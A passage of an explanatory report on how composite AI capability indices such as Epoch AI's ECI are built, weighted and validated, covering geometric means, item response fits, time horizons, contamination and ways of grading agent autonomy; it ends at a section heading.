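The OECD handbook points out that the weights in a weighted average are trade-offs, although people usually read them as statements of importance. Ten more points on FrontierCode raise a model's total by 1.5, and so do thirty more points on GDP.pdf. Anyone who uses the index to choose a model is accepting that trade-off, probably without having thought about it.

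Equal weights are also a choice, and the most common one. According to the handbook, they may sometimes disguise the lack of any basis for weighting. They can also become unequal in effect, unintentionally, when two indicators measure much the same thing. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science are in different categories, but both test a model on command-line tasks. If command-line skill explains most of the results on both, that one skill accounts for a quarter of the index.

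The handbook advises against automatically correcting for this by cutting the weight of any two tests whose results are closely correlated. In its example, an index of how ready countries are for online business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website have a correlation of 0.88, but they may still be two different aspects of adopting the technology. The builder of an index can't decide from the correlation alone and has to look at what the indicators measure.

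Several methods make the choice of weights more systematic. In budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points over the indicators, but experts start to contradict themselves when there are more than about ten or twelve. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the indicators two at a time, and the weights come from all the comparisons. Factor analysis derives weights from the correlations between the indicators, so it needs no experts, but an indicator can correlate strongly with the others without being important.

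The handbook uses such methods to rank 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite of eight indicators. Finland comes first with every method. On the same data, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights, fourth with budget allocation, and second with the analytic hierarchy process, which gives technology exports and university enrolment in science and engineering more than a fifth of the weight each. The weights therefore hardly matter when one system is clearly ahead on nearly everything. They matter most when systems with different strengths are close overall, which is when people tend to consult an index.

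### Averages and geometric means

Even with equal weights, the company must choose how to combine the three scores. It could use the ordinary average, which is their sum divided by three, or the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product.

| | Logic errors | Slow code | Security holes | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| Agent B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

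Agent A wins on the average but loses badly on the geometric mean. An average is fully compensatory, which means a high score on one part makes up for a low score on another at the same rate, however low that score falls. With a geometric mean, the lower the weak score gets, the more the other scores must rise to offset each further point lost. If agent A's developers raise its score for security holes from 10 to 20, its average goes up by 3.3 points and its geometric mean by 11.2. Raising its score for logic errors from 90 to 100 also adds 3.3 points to the average, but only 1.5 to the geometric mean. Ranking by geometric mean therefore gives developers much more reason to work on their product's weaknesses.

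Which rule is suitable also depends on the earlier steps. If the company applied min–max to just these two agents, agent A's scores would become 1, 1 and 0, and agent B's would become 0, 0 and 1, so both geometric means would be zero. A geometric mean makes sense only when a score of zero means none of the ability, but min–max gives a zero to whichever candidate does worst on a test.

When strength on one goal should never make up for weakness on another, the handbook suggests comparing candidates pair by pair, using only their order on each indicator. This prevents a large lead on one indicator from outweighing several small deficits. But agent A would win under this method because it is ahead on two indicators out of three, which might surprise the company. To rule out an agent that misses nine security holes in ten, the company would need a separate rule setting a minimum security score.

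Published AI indices mostly use averages. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that the model Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability on the Intelligence Index, giving it an overall score of 26.0. The geometric mean of the four scores is 23.7. A model that scored 25 in every category would rank below Mistral Large 4 on the index but above it by geometric mean.

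Some tests in the index are scored more strictly than the index as a whole. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks a "guardrail", a condition that held at the start and that the model was supposed to leave alone. FrontierCode also gives zero to a code change that fails any blocking check. But AutomationBench-AA makes up only 5% of the index, so a model that broke a guardrail in every task would lose at most five points out of 100. A company that cares about unwanted side effects would do better to look at the AutomationBench-AA result directly.

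### Testing the choices, and changing the tests

Because the score depends so much on judgment, the handbook recommends repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices and publishing the range of results. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the scores and ranks vary overall, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choice causes most of the variation.

If the test for security holes has weight w and the other two tests split the rest equally, agent A's weighted average is 90 − 80w, which falls below agent B's 60 once w exceeds 37.5%. With equal weights, w is 33.3%, so agent A would lose its lead if the company gave security only slightly more weight. With a weighted geometric mean, agent B takes the lead once w exceeds 18.5%. The two rules therefore disagree when w is between 18.5% and 37.5%, which includes equal weighting.

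If the weights are chosen at random, with every division among the three tests equally likely, agent A wins about 61% of the time when the scores are combined by an average and about a third of the time by a geometric mean. These figures don't determine which agent the company should buy, but an honest report of the ranking would include them because they show that the choice depends mainly on how much a missed security hole matters to the company.

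A further problem, much smaller for country rankings, is that builders of AI indices must keep replacing saturated tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, top models' scores fell from 73 points to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. In a September 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning that models had saturated. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and gave more weight to tests with secret questions, which developers can't train their models on.

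Each revision makes the index more useful for choosing between current models but less useful for tracking progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5 on a version with ten tests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 60 on version 4.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, topped the index with 65 in November. Comparing the first and last scores suggests almost no improvement in Anthropic's best model, while comparing the second and last suggests a gain of five points. Neither comparison is valid, because the tests changed in between.

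Rerunning all the old models on each new set of tests would solve this, but it would be expensive. According to The Decoder, running Claude Fable 5 through the whole index cost $9,940.

### A scale inferred from the scores

The ECI deals with replaced tests by estimating how hard each one is. A model can then get credit for scoring 40% on a hard test as well as 95% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that each model has one number for its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

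expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. METR uses the same S-shaped curve for time horizons, but it measures difficulty separately, by how long tasks take humans. Here, difficulty is estimated from the scores themselves, by finding the values of C, D and a that together best fit all the scores. The method is a form of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single exam questions.

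The slope determines how quickly a benchmark's scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
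| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For the model at 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives 0.37, which the formula converts to 59%. Multiplying by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives 0.97, which converts to 72%. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near its own difficulty, but it saturates quickly, while WeirdML remains informative over a range almost three times as wide.

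### How overlapping results link benchmarks

Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, provided that other models connect them. In an invented example, an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A middling model scores 73% on the easy test, so by the formula its capability is 10 points higher than the old model's. The middling model scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above the middling model's capability and 20 above the old model's. A new model scores 50% on the hard test, which puts its capability 20 points above the old model's. The old model never took the hard test, but the formula predicts a score of about 12%.

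In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the scores contain errors, so one connecting model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number of benchmarks as 41.

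The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Hardly any model does well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most scores on them fall on the flat lower part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The scores also can't determine the scale's unit or zero point. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each difference C − D the same, and so every prediction. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes wouldn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing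 and boiling points of water.

Scores can be converted from one version to the other with simple arithmetic. On the paper's original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. GPT-4.5 has 2.09, a third of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so it should score about 136.7 on the public scale. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 give it 137.6, close to that estimate after nearly a year of new models and benchmarks.

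As Epoch AI acknowledges, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In theory the ECI is an interval scale, so going from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### The Bayesian fit and its intervals

Ho and colleagues found the best values by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. The method starts with almost no assumptions about any model's capability or any benchmark's difficulty. It then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and draws sets that fit the scores well more often. A model's ECI is its average capability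 over all the draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so if the assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside.

The fit also has to allow for chance variation in the scores. Epoch AI assumes that the standard deviation of a score is

2s × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level, which the fit estimates as well. If s is 0.1, a model with an expected score of 50% will typically land within about 10 percentage points of it, and one with an expected score of 90% within about 6. The variation shrinks near the ends because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range say little about where the model belongs.

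Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI rescales every draw so that they score exactly 130 and 150. The other models' intervals therefore include the uncertainty about these two, and describe each model's position relative to them.

The fit gives some benchmarks more weight than others, although Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand. How much information a score gives about a model's capability depends on the benchmark's slope and noise. If two benchmarks are equally noisy and the model has the same expected score on both, the information increases with the square of the slope. By that rule, an ARC-AGI score would count nearly seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model near 145, because ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 is 2.6 times WeirdML's 0.08. ARC-AGI gets this extra weight because it separates models more sharply. The fit doesn't measure whether visual puzzles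 matter seven times as much as machine-learning problems.

The fit still lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. If the company's three tests had equal difficulty, slope and noise, the ECI formula would place agent A above agent B, just as the ordinary average does. Agent A's failure on security would show up as a large gap between its predicted and actual scores, but someone would have to look for it. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

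### The frontier in late 2026

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
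| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

These intervals come from bootstrapping, which refits the index to randomly resampled data, and not from the Bayesian fit. The four leading models are within a point and a half of one another and their intervals overlap almost completely, so their order could easily be different. The gap between them and GPT-5 is much larger than the uncertainty. The estimates are very rough far down the scale, where a version of StableLM, a small model from 2023, has a score of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72.

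Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since September. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading models, extended to 3 December 2026, gives a projected score of about 169, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175.

### What the statistics leave to judgment

People still choose which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. An ability that no benchmark covers can't affect the index, and an ability that appears in only one benchmark out of 41 can't affect it much unless that benchmark is unusually informative. Adding ten more coding tests would move the scale towards whatever those tests have in common, much as giving coding more weight would in a hand-built index.

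Some of the scores Epoch AI combines come from developers' own reports, and developers may publish only the results that make a model look good. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It has no similar way to correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that this is more common among models with downloadable weights. If so, the ECI would understate how far those models are behind the best closed models.

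The method also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Ho and colleagues call this assumption over-simplified, although they find that the resulting rankings match people's experience of using the models. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being excellent in its own field. A fit that converges doesn't establish the score's validity, which depends on whether results on so many different tests really reflect a single dimension.

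The same formula can produce different scales from different benchmarks. Anthropic has built an internal version of the ECI, according to an online profile called *Epoch AI*. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, and a score of 160 on Anthropic's index may represent a different level of capability from 160 on Epoch AI's.

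## How can one tell whether a combined score measures capability?

The ECI formula gives every model a capability number as long as enough shared results link the tests. It would do so even if the tests had little to do with capability, so reading the number as a measure of capability requires separate evidence. Psychologists call the search for such evidence validation. They distinguish several kinds of validity because a test can do well on one and badly on another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the following kinds, among others. The right-hand column applies them to the company's test of code-reviewing agents.

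| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example for code review |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a plausible test of the ability | Programmers recognise the tasks as code review |
| Content | The tasks represent all important aspects of the ability | The faults include security holes as well as logic errors |
| Ecological | The tasks resemble the real setting | The agent sees whole pull requests and has its usual tools |
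| Predictive | The score predicts later performance | Agents with higher scores let fewer faults through next month |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other tests of the same ability | Another company's review test ranks the agents similarly |
| Discriminant | The score does not merely track a different ability | Agents don't gain points just by formatting their answers well |

Truong and Koyejo follow a stricter definition by the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. Validity is then a yes-or-no fact, and evidence affects only how confident people can be about it. More commonly, validity means how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. If "general capability" is just a label for several separate abilities that happen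 to rise together, the ECI might predict new results well, which would support its validity in the common sense, and still be invalid under Borsboom's definition.

### Do the tests cover what the name claims?

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well benchmarks for language models meet these standards. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. After GPT-4o mini screened out most of these as irrelevant, 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

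Almost all of the 445 papers had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% chose tasks at least partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because calculators aren't allowed. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

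These percentages are approximate. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and the two experts' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.52). The review includes no papers from after 2024, and many tests in current indices are newer.

Combining benchmarks lets one test cover what another leaves out, but the combined score still misses anything they all leave out. That probably includes work that a program can't score. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index of automatically scored tests could miss this weakness in judgment entirely, unless judgment happens to improve at the same rate as the skills the tests measure.

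### One dimension or several?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank in coding.

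Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks when the data cover many years. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 6 to 16 because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among 10-year-olds. A high correlation across models from several years therefore doesn't establish that one ability separates this month's leading models.

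Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for about half the variation. In people, a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in mental test scores. The largest weights in the first component for AI models are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model scores high on it by doing well across many benchmarks.

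Epoch AI gives no percentage for the second component, but it is only slightly larger than components found in random data of the same shape. This component gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all from Anthropic, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The remaining components are consistent with noise. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

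The analysis doesn't show why the first component is so large, but Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so developers who raise it improve their models at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the ECI would meet Borsboom's definition only in the deep one.

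The difference also affects what the company can infer about kinds of code that no benchmark covers. A higher ECI is good evidence in a deep world that an agent will also be better at reviewing code in an unusual programming language, but weak evidence in a contingent world unless the developer happened to train the agent on that language. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A new benchmark of something unusual that is absent from models' training data would be a better test, but outsiders rarely know what that data contains.

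Model size may also explain part of the general dimension among open models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to represent the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Methods borrowed from human testing overlook size because people have no equivalent. Kearns's alternative lets size influence several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor then disappears, and the estimated abilities predict results on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an approach that predicts scores directly from a few summary components. Repeating the analysis on the leading closed models would be difficult because their developers rarely publish sizes.

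Even if a single dimension describes most differences between models, it can hide large gains in one field. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend.

### From one axis to four

A single capability scale works much worse when it includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The ECI formula cannot represent this difference, because it assumes that whoever has the higher capability also has the higher expected score on every test.

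In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of the index with four abilities. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. In simplified notation:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and the a's are how much each one counts on that benchmark. The letter d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam. Suppose a puzzle test uses only the first ability and a science test only the second, each with a weight of 1, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing. A person with abilities of 2 and −1 should score 88% on the puzzles and 27% on the science, while a model with abilities of −1 and 2 should score 27% on the puzzles and 88% on the science.

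The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
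| Legacy question-answering | Older tests, mostly saturated | Below people, but nobody had run the newest models on these tests |

When one axis is split into four, the human groups' positions relative to AI vary by axis. In the scientific result, domain experts score 43% on one multiple-choice chemistry test and the best model scores 81%, but the test covers the whole field and rewards breadth of recall, which is different from research ability.

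The estimates are fragile because only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker. At first, repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and assumed that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the last. With these changes, all ten fits agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every human group on agentic tasks.

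The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-axis version fitted to the same data. These data include people and tests that people find easy, where a single axis does worst. Among AI models alone, Epoch AI found only weak signs of a second dimension. One number is therefore reasonable for comparing models with each other, but poor for comparing a model with the person whose work it might take over. The company needs both comparisons because it has to choose between two agents and decide whether an agent should replace its engineers.

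Even with the extra axes, a strong ability still offsets a weak one, because the abilities are added together within each benchmark. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit never converged.

### Agreement between the ECI and time horizons

The ECI correlates strongly with nearly all of its benchmarks, but that is weak evidence of validity because Epoch AI calculates it from those benchmarks. Time horizons are a better check because METR measures them with its own tasks and timings. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the score. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The median was 62% when the same test was run on each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

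The ECI and the time horizon do agree, but newer models tend to score higher on both, so release dates alone would probably predict time horizons fairly well. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks that a program can score. If performance on such tasks is a misleading guide to capability, the two measures could agree and both be wrong.

Ho and colleagues' fitted line nearly matches the rule of thumb from Epoch AI of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon:

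time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the public one, so a rise of 0.188 corresponds to about 4.5 points on the public scale.

The number of points per doubling depends on which version of METR's estimates one uses. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 23.8 points apart in Epoch AI's September data. METR's original horizons for them, 5.4 and 138 minutes, are 4.7 doublings apart, which gives 5.1 points per doubling. The Time Horizon 1.1 estimates, 3.5 and 214 minutes, are 5.9 doublings apart, which gives 4.0. Neither figure is precise, because GPT-4's position on the index is uncertain by several points.

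People also apply the rule to the 80% horizon, although it was originally based on the 50% horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, fits a separate line for each. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Mythos Preview, the predicted 50% horizon rises from 18.8 to 40.3 hours and the predicted 80% horizon from 2.6 to 5.5 hours. Both slightly more than double, so the rule carries over reasonably well. We would expect this if success rates fall about equally steeply with task length for all models, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

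The consultant published these predictions before METR had results for either model, which makes them a better test than a line fitted to existing results. METR then measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, little more than half the prediction. However, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that METR had tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's score was for the version it launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, so it is unclear whether the prediction succeeded. The predicted 50% horizon of 40.3 hours could not be tested, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks.

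The rule is best supported for models with horizons between a few minutes and a few hours. Using it to turn a projected ECI score into a horizon of weeks assumes the relationship holds in a range nobody has checked. Naam argues that such projections already greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

### Lewis's objection to the units

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. To have them, a measure's score must track the measured quantity almost exactly, and that quantity must be nearly identical to the thing people care about. Sprint times meet both conditions for running speed. But if one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, nobody concludes that the first is 50% better at maths. A score that meets the conditions only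 loosely can still show who is better, but not by how much.

In the ECI, the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% adds about 2 units, and so does a rise from 88% to 98%. With a straight line, the first gain would be almost four times as large as the second. Yet Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the data about equally well, with an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve.

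Lewis considers this a minor problem overall. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so changing the curve would mostly alter the small gaps. Lewis is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and many test multi-step reasoning, which developers were training their models to do at the time. The ECI may have shifted towards measuring the newer models' strengths, which would make their progress look faster. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since the fit may have corrected for the steeper slopes as intended.

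Time horizons are measured in hours, so they have a true zero and equal units. But Lewis objects that hours of human work may not be proportional to capability. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of tasks completed, so the same results look like steady progress when plotted as tasks completed and explosive progress when plotted in hours. Lewis suggests that this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, the exponential curve may reflect how human completion times grow with difficulty more than how AI capability grows.

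Treating each additional hour as an equal step in capability also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis uses 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain would then exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, which is large but plausible.

The choice of axis can therefore change the description of progress without changing any of the results. Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained a steady 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling of time horizons, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or about sevenfold growth. The same progress is therefore steady in ECI points and exponential in time horizons. People's impressions of progress are not a reliable way to choose between axes, either. Many people thought the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the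 one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by Ho and colleagues' estimates it may have been twice as large.

### What remains without equal intervals

The best reply to Lewis is that many uses of a score don't need equal intervals. Suppose someone replaces every capability C in the ECI with 2^C, does the same to the difficulties, and rewrites the formula to undo the change. The gaps between models change, but their order and every predicted score stay the same. A company that wants to know whether an agent will catch 80% or 95% of faults can use either version.

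One can also test a score's predictions. Nguyen and Fithian judged their versions of the time horizon with proper scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe. If a scale predicts an 80% chance of success for many new tasks and the agent completes about 80% of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. They are useful even if equal steps on the scale don't mean equal steps in capability.

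Lewis accepts much of this. A higher score is usually evidence of a better model, and measures can improve by predicting real outcomes better, as they have in football without anyone defining a unit of footballing ability. But ordering depends on a dominant dimension, and the four-axis results suggest that this assumption fails when people are compared with models. Calibration holds only for tasks similar to those on which it was checked, so an agent that forecasts accurately on old pull requests may forecast poorly on a new kind of code.

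The choice of units also matters for long-range forecasts. Suppose an agent's time horizon rises from 2 hours to 4 in four months. If progress is steady in hours, the horizon will be 10 hours a year later, but if it is steady in doublings, it will be 32. Forecasters can check which scale has predicted better so far, and for METR's early data, steady doubling did much better than a straight line in hours. That is a good reason to use doublings for the next forecast of time horizons, but it doesn't establish that capability itself is growing exponentially.

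Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative because people care about them directly. The company's count of serious faults that reach customers is a similar measure. A drop from four a month to two is a halving, whatever scale someone uses for the agent's ability. But the count also depends on the engineers' checks and the difficulty of the work, so it can't replace a measure of capability.

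### Contamination, selective reporting and the choice of tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark material. If the company's agent would catch 70% of the faults in unfamiliar pull requests but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76%. The company could detect this by comparing results on old pull requests with results on equally difficult ones written after the agent's training ended. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

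Selective reporting can inflate a score even when a model has memorised nothing. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model that would each score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 from chance alone. The best of the ten will score about 63, and if the developer publishes only that result, the model will look better than a rival that scored 60 on its only attempt. Kearns cites a case from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Singh and colleagues showed in 2025 that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the leaderboard's comparisons.

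Kearns argues that using many benchmarks should make estimates more reliable even if each has problems. This is true when the errors are independent. If chance moves each score by about 3 points, it moves the average of ten scores by only about 1. But if a developer has trained on all ten tests and gained 3 points on each, the average is 3 points too high. Adding tests reduces this error only if some of them are new or secret.

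A combined score can also change when the tests used to calculate it change. Anthropic based its internal ECI score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, after using 25 for earlier models. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* assumes that Anthropic also recalculated the older models' scores on the smaller set, and refits the line relating scores to time horizons. The predicted 50% horizon for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours and the 80% horizon from 5.5 to 4.6 hours, although the model was the same. Both fell by about a sixth, equivalent to a little over one ECI point by the rule of thumb. Some of the change may be error from reading the scores off a chart.

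The published uncertainty intervals don't cover this kind of change, because the Bayesian fit in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) takes the list of benchmarks as given. A simple additional check is to drop each test in turn and recalculate. With the company's three tests and an ordinary average, agent A beats agent B by 63 to 60. Dropping the security test widens A's lead to 90 to 60, while dropping either of the other tests instead puts A behind by 50 to 60.

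## How much autonomy are AI systems given in use, and how often do they succeed?

Autonomy in use is how much a deployed system does without human approval or correction. It depends on people's habits as well as on the model, so it can change while capability stays the same. At work, people pick the tasks, watch with varying degrees of attention and step in when something looks wrong, whereas benchmark scores and time horizons come from tests in which nobody interrupts the agent and nothing depends on the result.

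### Grading autonomy by role and by code

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent's autonomy by what its user does. To keep capability out of the comparison, its example uses the same model, tools and request at every level. The model can operate a computer, and the request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT.

The five levels describe the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At level 2, a collaborator edits the agent's plan, does part of the work (such as analysing the data) and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and request changes.

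Since developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, the essay proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers how the agent behaves. It also suggests testing agents with a user taking part, because an ordinary benchmark, which the agent completes alone, can't show when the agent would have asked for help.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose grading an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the program that connects a model to its tools and controls what runs when. They score the code for impact and oversight, and demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. For a code-reviewing agent, an inspector might check whether the agent's account has permission to merge changes and whether the program waits for a person's approval first. This is cheaper and safer than running the agent.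 But the code can't show whether people read a change before they approve it, so the inspector would also need records of use.

### What users of Claude Code allow

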